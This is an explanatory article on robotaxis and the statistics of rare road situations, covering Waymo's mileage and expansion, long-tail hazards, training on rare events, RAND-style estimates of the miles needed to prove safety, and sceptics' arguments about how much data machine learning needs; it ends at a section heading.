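# Self-driving cars, abundant data and rare situations on the road

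## How a self-driving car works and why rare situations are the hard part

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, to drive without a human at the wheel. Its main commercial form is the robotaxi. Passengers hail it with a phone app, and it arrives with the driver's seat empty. Waymo, which began as a Google research project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Several American and Chinese firms compete with it.

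These firms have far more driving experience than any person. In October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet was adding about 50 million more each quarter. An American who drives a typical 13,500 miles a year for sixty years covers about 800,000 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven the equivalent of more than 350 such lifetimes on real roads. The company has also run billions of miles in simulation. By comparison, a teenager can usually pass a driving test after about fifty hours of practice.

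Despite all that experience, driverless cars arrived years later than the industry had promised, and their success is partial. They work in chosen areas of chosen cities, with people on call to help, and they still make mistakes around road closures, school buses and police signals. Some observers conclude that systems that need a lot of data struggle with rare events, while others conclude that enough data eventually works. Still others attribute the delay to how safe a driverless car must be before anyone will allow it on the road, or attribute the success to the maps, rules and remote staff that engineers added to the learning software. Judging between these explanations requires some understanding of what the software does.

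### One second of driving

A robotaxi is moving at 25 miles an hour along a residential street. A delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, and a cyclist is riding between the robotaxi and the van. Over the next second, the robotaxi will travel about 37 feet (11 metres) and its computers will run the same chain of steps roughly ten times.

A self-driving car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, which the software needs to read traffic lights, brake lights and signs. Lidar units fire laser pulses and time the echoes. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has made a round trip of 120 metres, so it hit something 60 metres away. Millions of these echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave, and it works better in rain and fog. Waymo combines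 all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. A Waymo car also matches its lidar points against a detailed map that the company made beforehand. This locates the car to within centimetres, and the map shows where lane lines, kerbs and stop signs should be.

The software then identifies objects in the measurements. It uses neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on millions of examples instead of writing rule by rule. The networks draw a box around each cluster of points and pixels and attach a label, a speed and a heading. In this scene, the output would include a stationary van and a cyclist moving at 10 miles an hour. The software compares each round of measurements with the one before, so it can keep track of the cyclist even when a parked car briefly blocks the view.

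Knowing where everyone is now does not suffice, because the robotaxi needs a path for the next several seconds. The cyclist might swing left around the van or stop behind it. A prediction network, which developers train on recordings of how real road users moved, gives each of these futures a probability. Planning software then compares possible paths for the robotaxi itself. Designs vary a good deal, but a common core is to pick the plan with the lowest expected cost:

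expected cost of a plan = the sum, over all predicted futures, of (probability of that future × cost of the plan in that future)

Suppose, for example, that the network predicts a 70% chance that the cyclist swings left and a 30% chance that the cyclist stops. Overtaking at once carries a penalty of 100 if the cyclist swings left, because the car might hit the cyclist, and no penalty if the cyclist stops, so its expected penalty is 70. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 for the delay in either case. The planner therefore slows down, and it would overtake only if the chance of a swing fell below 5%. A real planner compares many more paths, adds penalties for harsh braking and for breaking traffic law, and treats some limits as absolute.

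Control is the last step and usually causes the least trouble. It converts the chosen path into a steering angle and a brake or motor command, measures how far the car has strayed from the path, and corrects the error.

The sum in the planning step covers only the futures that the prediction step supplied. If a loose trolley is about to roll out of the back of the van and no predicted future contains a trolley, the planner gives that event no weight. Engineers guard against this with extra following distance and with separate checks that brake for any solid object in the path, whatever its label. These measures help with a trolley, but much less when the right response depends on what something means, as with a hand signal. Some developers, including Tesla, have replaced most of the chain with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps sensor input to a driving path. This removes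 the hand-offs between steps, but the network must still learn from its training how a rolling trolley moves.

### Supervised and driverless systems

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and most arguments about self-driving cars depend on the difference between level 2 and level 4. A level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road at all times and take over when the software makes a mistake. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company sells to private owners, is a level 2 system. A level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving and must also handle its own failures. If a sensor breaks or the road ahead is impassable, the car must stop safely without relying on anyone inside.

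A level 4 system fulfills this promise only within its operational design domain: the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which its developer and regulators allow it to drive. The part passengers notice is the geofence, the mapped boundary outside which the car will not drive itself. The domain can grow or shrink. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Earlier that year, it took its cars off freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July, but continued service on ordinary streets (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

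The two levels also produce different kinds of evidence. On supervised miles, the software drives while a human watches and can take over. The human catches many mistakes before they turn into crashes, so a clean record reflects the skill of both the human and the software. On rider-only miles, there is no human driver in the vehicle to correct the software's mistakes. One company can produce both kinds in the same city within a few months. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to take the human supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*), and by mid-September all four cities had public driverless rides. Despite the name, many rider-only miles have no rider either. In California, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in the third quarter of 2026 were empty, according to Hubbard's reading of state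 regulators' data.

A driverless car may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, a worker answers a query from the car or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates. According to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in early December 2026 that the company's Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, sometimes get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely.

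### The long tail

Most driving is repetitive. Cars follow other cars, stop at lights and wait for pedestrians, and software handled much of this tolerably well years before anyone removed the human driver. The hard part is what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If a thousand different oddities each occur once in a million miles, a car will encounter one of them about every thousand miles, or about once a month for an ordinary American driver.

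Rare situations can cause problems with recognition, sensing or prediction. When a mattress slides off a pickup truck on the freeway, the software may struggle to recognize it because it may have few examples of mattresses in traffic. It also has to determine whether the object is solid and whether it will keep moving. At a flooded underpass, cameras and lidar detect a flat surface but can't measure the depth of the water. Google's test cars once encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. Detecting a person and a wheelchair was feasible, but recorded traffic data offered little guidance for predicting where she would go next.

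Other cases involve only familiar things. For example, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. The software may detect the officer and the light correctly and still fail, because it also has to apply the rule that the gesture overrides the light and determine whether the officer is waving at its car or the one in the next lane. Another example is a school bus stopped on the far side of the road with its red lights flashing. American states generally require oncoming traffic to stop too, with exceptions that depend on whether a median divides the road. The software has to apply the right rule in time, because a mistake could kill a child who steps out from behind the bus.

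Remote assistance gives a rough idea of how often self-driving cars meet rare situations. Hubbard counts 161,824 occasions in California in the third quarter of 2026 on which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per thousand miles. The measure is rough because some of those occasions must concern routine matters, such as a blocked pick-up spot, and a car can also mishandle a strange scene without requesting help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no script for as the company enters more cities.

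A person who has never come across a mattress on a freeway will usually do something sensible anyway. People can do this with little or no specific practice because they have high sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. Low sample efficiency hardly matters in common situations for a company with a large fleet, which can collect more examples. It matters in the long tail of rare situations, where examples are scarce. A teenager's fifty hours of practice make the software's 300 million miles look very inefficient, but the comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how people, objects and animals behave.

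### From desert races to paid rides

The modern effort began with contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In March 2004 it offered a million dollars for the fastest driverless vehicle over about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and a Stanford University team won. DARPA held the 2007 contest in a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among other moving cars. A Carnegie Mellon University team won. The course had no pedestrians or cyclists, so it left out many of the rare situations that occur on real roads.

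Google hired several of the leading engineers from these contests and started its own project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars, the first trip on public roads with nobody aboard who could take over the driving. The project became the company Waymo a year later. Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, eleven years after the project started and thirteen after the contest in the mock town. Even then, it offered them only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry.

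Robotaxi services have grown quickly, but only recently. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi program, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. According to company figures quoted by Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 number, and had passed 20 million in all by February 2026. Most of its driverless rides up to that point had therefore taken place within little more than a year.

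### The scale of service in late 2026

On 30 October 2026 Waymo's own map showed service in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next, Hong reported. Other counts from that autumn differ, partly because Waymo kept opening in new cities and partly because people draw the boundaries differently. After launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas above a table of 14, and noted that San José would make 15. Waymo then opened in Las Vegas on 14 September. Herger's table implies a fleet of roughly 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles. In February Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week nationally, across six metropolitan areas. By September California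 alone accounted for about 357,000 a week, on Hubbard's figures, so the national total is almost certainly well above the February number. Waymo had also planned to start commercial service in London in September, but it still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. Its American rivals are smaller. Tesla's robotaxi zone in Houston covered about 250 square miles in late October, according to Lambert. AIAIAI.FYI lists Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, which runs vehicles without steering wheels, and Uber and the Hyundai-backed firm Motional, which took the safety drivers out of their Las Vegas cars at the start of December. In China the main operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu's Apollo Go service was already giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025, by the company's own count.

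## The arithmetic of rare events

A developer of self-driving cars needs miles of driving to discover which kinds of hazard exist, to teach the software to handle them, and to prove that the result is safe. These three purposes require vastly different numbers of miles. People who argue about the technology often quote a figure in the billions without mentioning that it comes from a calculation of how many miles it would take to prove safety. That figure has little bearing on how much driving a network needs in order to learn.

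### Discovering what can happen

Suppose a car's software mishandles one hazard per million miles, and engineers can permanently fix any kind of hazard after seeing it once. The company drives 100 million miles and records about 100 of these hazards. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of hazard there are.

If there are 10 equally common kinds of hazard, each turns up about ten times, and the engineers will almost certainly see and fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally rare kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The company still records about 100 hazards, with only about a 5% chance that any kind repeats. Fixing them removes about 0.1% of the risk, so the car goes from one hazard per million miles to one per 1.001 million. Halving the risk would take about 69 billion miles.

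In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented to a NASA workshop, the engineer Philip Koopman (2018) gave a similar example in which cars drive a billion test miles and meet a surprise every million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

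Some real hazards are more common than others, and a mixture of common and rare ones can mislead people more than either extreme. Suppose half of all hazards come from 10 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. In the first 100 million miles, engineers will probably find all 10 common kinds, which roughly doubles the distance between hazards. In the next 100 million miles, the same effort barely increases that distance. Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling ("heavy tail" is another name for the long tail). In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing.

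Whether the tail on real roads is that heavy is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after the phrase. His later argument rests on combinations of features. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, his 2026 essay, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. In the first, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the second, it must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Fifty ordinary features, taken four at a time, give more than 230,000 scenes.

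Few of those scenes need to be learned separately, though. A driver who understands that the person holding the sign is controlling the traffic can handle thousands of them. Koopman recalls slowing down because something looked odd about a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He did not need earlier examples of that scene. The number of kinds of rare event therefore depends partly on the learner, and 100,000 kinds for one system might be a few hundred for another that generalises better.

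No developer knows the true number of kinds, but there is a way to estimate how much remains unseen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next hazard is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of hazards seen

If a hazard drawn at random from the log is the only one of its kind, it would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. The next hazard should be new about as often as such hazards occur in the log, so their share is the estimate. In the example with 10 kinds, almost no kind appears exactly once among 100 hazards, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, nearly every hazard in the log is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%. The true figure is 99.9%. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery by AI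 systems, notes that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of events. A log of 100 hazards therefore gives an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

A number like this is useful because the industry's standard, SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), requires one, at least implicitly. SOTIF covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It requires developers to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", according to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

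The estimate still depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest one practical definition: a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. A company that recalculates the estimate every week and stops testing as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop after a lucky week. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the unseen share that stays valid however often the tester checks it. Under the paper's assumptions, the unseen share eventually falls to zero, but no number of tests chosen in advance can guarantee that it has become small, because a heavy enough tail of rare failures would keep it near 100%.

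Finding every kind takes longer still. Statisticians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who buys packets to complete a set and gets mostly duplicates towards the end. With 10 equally common kinds, a complete set takes about 29 hazards on average, or 29 million miles. With 100,000, it takes about 1.2 million hazards, or 1.2 trillion miles, roughly what all American drivers cover in five months. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) addresses the reverse question of how rare a category must be before a dataset of a given size may have missed it. That is a more attainable goal, and it matches the practical question in Koopman's essay of whether developers can catch enough edge cases to tolerate the rest. He thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all.

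### Learning from events that hardly ever occur

So far we have assumed that engineers can fix a hazard after seeing it once. A neural network usually needs many examples, and Koopman warns that even with them, retraining sometimes fails to fix the problem. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains part of the difficulty: critical events make up so little of ordinary driving data that a network has trouble learning from them.

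A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of samples and calculates, for each one, which small change to the parameters would have improved the output. It then adjusts the parameters by the average of these changes, which is an estimate of the gradient. The changes vary a lot from sample to sample, but with enough samples the random parts cancel and a common direction remains.

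Suppose one sample in a million contains a critical event, such as a near miss. In a simplified version of the problem, each uneventful sample contributes a change of +1 or −1 at random, so these changes average zero. Each critical sample contributes +1 on average, with random variation of about the same size. When the program adds up n samples, the signal is about n/1,000,000 and the noise is about the square root of n. In a batch of a million samples, the signal is 1 and the noise is 1,000. The signal equals the noise only when the batch reaches a trillion samples.

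If engineers could pick out the critical samples and drop the rest, one critical sample would give a signal as large as the noise. Collecting it would take about a million raw samples, compared with a trillion without the sorting.

Liu and Feng prove a general result of this sort. They compare the variance of the gradient estimate, which is the square of its noise, with and without the uneventful samples:

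variance using all samples ≥ (1 ÷ fraction of samples that are critical) × variance using only the critical ones

They call the growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. If critical events become ten times rarer and the variance from the critical samples stays the same, this lower limit becomes ten times higher.

The theorem assumes that uneventful samples contribute nothing on average and that a sample's typical effect on the parameters is equally large whether or not it is critical. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the second assumption holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. A network that already handles ordinary traffic well should get only small corrections from it, so the handicap late in training is probably smaller than the formula suggests. They reply that the assumptions keep the mathematics simple and that the variance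 can grow dramatically even without them. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a real driving system.

Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception the common cases often outnumber the rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), points out that training on crashes alone is not enough. The network also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash, so that it learns from successes as well as failures.

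Liu and Feng consider the shape of the tail inessential. This is compatible with Koopman's argument, because he is writing about discovering hazards and they are writing about learning from them. In the earlier example of a car with only 10 kinds of hazard, the engineers discover all of them easily. But hazards still occur only once per million miles, so the training signal from them is just as weak as it would be with 100,000 kinds.

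The curse also applies to a particular way of learning, in which a program averages over whatever the fleet happens to record. Developers can collect, simulate or give extra weight to rare events. Liu and Feng also see how quickly people learn to drive as a reason to hope that systems that generalise and reason better could manage without vast amounts of driving data.

### Proving that the system is safe

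For proof by test driving, the tester treats the car as a sealed box and counts only miles and crashes. The simplest case is a perfect record. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The tester wants to know how large p could be before the chance of a perfect record falls to 5%. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. If no event occurs in n miles, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

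*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 3/n to equal that rate, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. At the time Google had 55 test cars and had logged 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo's 300 million miles now exceed the target, but the formula applies only to a record with no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

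Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. Random variation in a count is about the square root of the count, so this precision requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

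Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the random variation in the smaller number, which is just enough for a test that passes a car no safer than human drivers 5% of the time and a car 20% safer 80% of the time. With 5 billion miles, a car that was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

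Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same questions need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet must show (Kalra and Paddock) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
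| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's mileage is larger than every figure in the injury and crash columns but far below the billions in the deaths column. A fleet of its size can therefore now test whether it has a lower injury rate than human drivers.

The largest figures also apply to small improvements over human drivers. The robotaxi commentator Brad Templeton, in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, objects that journalists turned a claim about the limits of road testing into a claim that nobody could ever test these cars. He grants that a car ten times safer than human drivers would need far fewer miles to prove it is safer. Such a car has about a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car that is only as safe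 as human drivers. The developer of the safer car could reasonably hope to pass a test of that length.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the human benchmark is uncertain, since many injuries and crashes go unreported and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, adds that each software update may invalidate the miles driven before it. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and gets new software every week. Each version covers less than 4 million miles, and a week without a death would only rule out death rates more than about 70 times the human one. Most of the behaviour carries over between updates, so treating each one as a completely new car is too strict. But a tester who adds all the miles together assumes that no update made the car worse in any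 rare situation, and the miles alone can't establish that.

Engineers have some confidence in a car from design checks and other tests before the driving begins. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, whose colleagues at City, University of London reworked the RAND problem, prefers to ask how much driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous. An engineer who gives each possibility 50% should become 73% confident in the safer one after 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who starts at 90% should end at 96%. Much of the final confidence comes from evidence they already had, and the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

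Of the three needs, only proof would require a large amount of driving from any learner, however sample-efficient. A system that generalised as well as a person could discover hazards and learn to handle them from far fewer examples. It would still need to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass the test in the first row of the table, because the formula does not take into account how the driver learned. The difficulty predates modern machine learning. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing for life-critical software in general.

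Human drivers could not prove their safety from their own mileage either. Fifty hours of practice at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles, and by the rule of three, a learner who kills nobody in that distance has only shown a death rate below one per 500 miles. A lifetime of 800,000 miles without a death lowers the limit to about one per 270,000 miles, still hundreds of times the actual human rate. Licensing authorities accept new drivers anyway because they know how millions of similar people have driven, but they have no comparable record for a new automated driving system.

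## The view that data-hungry learners stall on rare events

Fifty hours of practice teach most teenagers to drive, although they cannot prove that a teenager is a safe driver. Yann LeCun has asked for years why machines need so much more. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing a different kind of AI. In *Learning From Observation*, he writes that many people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours, while algorithms that copy recorded drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and algorithms that learn by trial and error need millions. "Clearly we're missing something big," he writes.

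LeCun repeated the point several times in 2026. In February he said that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, according to Gairola's *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that nobody had built a level 5 car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). In November he answered Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived by saying that fully self-driving cars did not exist yet, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

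Few people dispute that machines learn to drive inefficiently. It is much less clear that this inefficiency must keep them from becoming as reliable as human drivers, and other sceptics make most of the argument that it must.

### Why more data might not be enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued in a 2016 interview that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with anything they had not seen before. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," he writes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, which reprinted the interview seven years later. He gives the example of a parade. A person who has never seen one can reason that the street is full of people, so it would be best to stop and wait. A network that has learned to recognise pedestrians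 one at a time may fail to interpret the crowd.

Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University and has advised NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a relevant crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Cummings argues that such systems lack judgment under uncertainty, since they make statistical guesses and cannot detect when a guess is bad.

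François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, provided a theory to go with these examples. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, so a high score reveals little about how the system will cope with something new. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure of intelligence is

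intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × how far the task differs from past experience) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

If a robotaxi company collects a hundred times more data and halves its cars' failures, the cars have become more skilled, but their learning method is no more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The measure divides by experience, which has grown far more than skill. Chollet gave level 5 driving as an example of the broad ability that machines lacked, because the car would have to handle situations its makers did not foresee.

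Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A neural network is reliable in situations that resemble its training examples and unreliable elsewhere.
2. Roads keep producing situations that resemble none of the examples, however many the company collects.
3. Driving data does not teach a network to work out what to do in such a situation.
4. So each extra million miles brings a smaller improvement, and the improvement runs out before the car is as reliable as a human driver.

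A lot depends on what "resemble" means. In the strict mathematical sense, networks do more than interpolate, or fill in the gaps between their examples. Sceptics often say otherwise, but LeCun himself helped to show this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), written with Balestriero and Pesenti. The paper points out that a new sample counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of the training samples. This almost never happens with more than about a hundred measurements per sample, and a camera image contains millions. Every image a robotaxi processes is new in that sense, and the car handles nearly all of them. Resemblance must therefore mean similarity in the features that the network has learned to extract, and better features let it handle a wider range of situations, though how wide has to be found by testing.

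The conclusion also depends on where the failure rate would stop falling, if it ever did, and the premises do not establish that. Diminishing returns are compatible with unlimited progress. If quadrupling the data always halved the failure rate, each halving would take four times as much data as the last, but the rate would keep falling toward zero. Even if the rate did level off, it could do so below the human crash rate. If a car met something baffling every 10,000 miles and crashed on one in a thousand of those occasions, it would crash for this reason once per 10 million miles. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have a reported crash about every half a million miles. A car can therefore remain bad at handling novelty and still be safe, provided it usually responds by slowing down or stopping. The main results would then be blocked streets and calls for help, though stopping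 is itself dangerous on a freeway.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a fleet should do worse when it enters a new city and recover only after driving there for a while. The tenth city should take almost as much preparation as the second. Cummings explains that a network trained to detect one city's buses may misjudge the different buses in the next, so engineers have to keep updating it.

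On this view, the cars should also fail at things that a person would solve on first sight. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the maker of the Roomba, describes an incident outside his house in San Francisco. A FedEx truck was unloading on a steep, narrow hill, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Three times, Brooks had to walk straight at the car until it backed up. Nobody was hurt, and the car eventually turned round and left, he assumes because a remote worker had told it to. He writes that any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have found another way. Brooks could not know what the car's software had detected, but its repeated attempts fit Marcus's description of a system that cannot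 reason about an odd scene.

On this view, repairs should not carry over much either, because a fix would deal with the case that prompted it and the next failure would be slightly different. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, makes a similar argument about Waymo's recall of about 4,000 cars after some of them had driven into freeway construction zones or coned-off lanes on 13 occasions. He predicts that AI will hit a plateau as it moves into the physical world. But his example doesn't fit the argument well because, as he says, construction is hardly rare, and a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles has driven past many cones. A lack of examples might explain trouble with one unusual layout of signs, but poor design or testing is at least as good an explanation for trouble with construction zones in general.

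The argument would be weaker if later cities needed less local driving than earlier ones and if failures declined even in situations that engineers had never worked on.

### Counting the hours

LeCun's figure of 20 hours is on the low side. It is the legal minimum for driving lessons in France, but most American states require about 50 hours of supervised practice for teenagers, and the British licensing authority estimates that learners take 45 hours of lessons and practise privately for another 22. A more serious problem is that people are not good drivers when they get their licence.

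In *Driving experience, crashes and traffic citations of teenage beginning drivers* (2003), McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf followed American teenagers through their first year of driving alone. The chance of a first crash was about 5% in the first month and averaged half that per month over the next eleven. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak examined crash records from Nova Scotia in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving* (2003) and found that new drivers' crash rate fell by about 40% in roughly half a year. People mature little in six months, so practice must account for a large part of the drop.

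Drivers keep improving for years. Tefft (2017), in *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that American drivers aged 16 and 17 were in about 1,430 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 330 for drivers in their thirties. (These rates are higher than Kalra and Paddock's because Tefft counts every driver involved in a crash.) Some of the difference arises because teenagers take more risks. But extra practice helps, even before the licence test. When Sweden let people start practising at 16 instead of 17½, those who started early more than doubled their practice, to nearly 120 hours, and afterwards had roughly 40% fewer crashes per mile, according to Gregersen and colleagues in *Sixteen years age limit for learner drivers in Sweden* (2000). Their families may have been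 more careful to begin with, so the true effect could be smaller.

The machine's side of the comparison also needs correcting, because Waymo's 300 million miles include all the driving its cars have done since they were good enough to carry the public. When Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in October 2020, it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and about 15 billion in simulation.

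| Driver | Driving experience | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| American teenager passing the test | about 1,500 miles | allowed to drive alone; at 16–17, about 1,430 crashes per 100 million miles |
| The same driver half a year later | about 5,000 miles | crash rate perhaps 40% below the first month's |
| American aged 30 | about 170,000 miles | about 330 crashes per 100 million miles over the following decade |
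| Waymo, October 2020 | about 20 million road miles and 15 billion simulated | driverless rides in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Waymo, October 2026 | more than 300 million road miles and well over 15 billion simulated | driverless rides in 15 US cities |

The third row assumes 12,000 miles of driving a year from the age of 16. To start a public service, Waymo needed about 13,000 times as much road driving as the learner's 1,500 miles, and about 120 times as much as the 30-year-old's total. The second ratio seems fairer, since a company would not be allowed to run a taxi fleet that drove like a 16-year-old. But it still understates the gap in one respect, because the 30-year-old could have driven in Boston in the snow as well as in suburban Phoenix.

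Including simulated miles would push the ratio back up to nearly 90,000, but they are hard to count. Engineers rerun the same few seconds of driving many times to check a new version of the software, and the network learns nothing from much of that mileage. Tesla's owners had driven more than 7 billion supervised miles by early 2026, but the company trains on clips selected from those miles, so its total also doesn't measure what its network learned from.

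LeCun is therefore right that the gap is large, a factor of a hundred or more on the most generous count. It may matter less commercially, because Waymo has to teach the skill only once and can then copy it to every car. Divided among its roughly 3,800 cars, 300 million miles is about 79,000 miles per car, less than half of what the 30-year-old has driven.

### What a sixteen-year-old already knows

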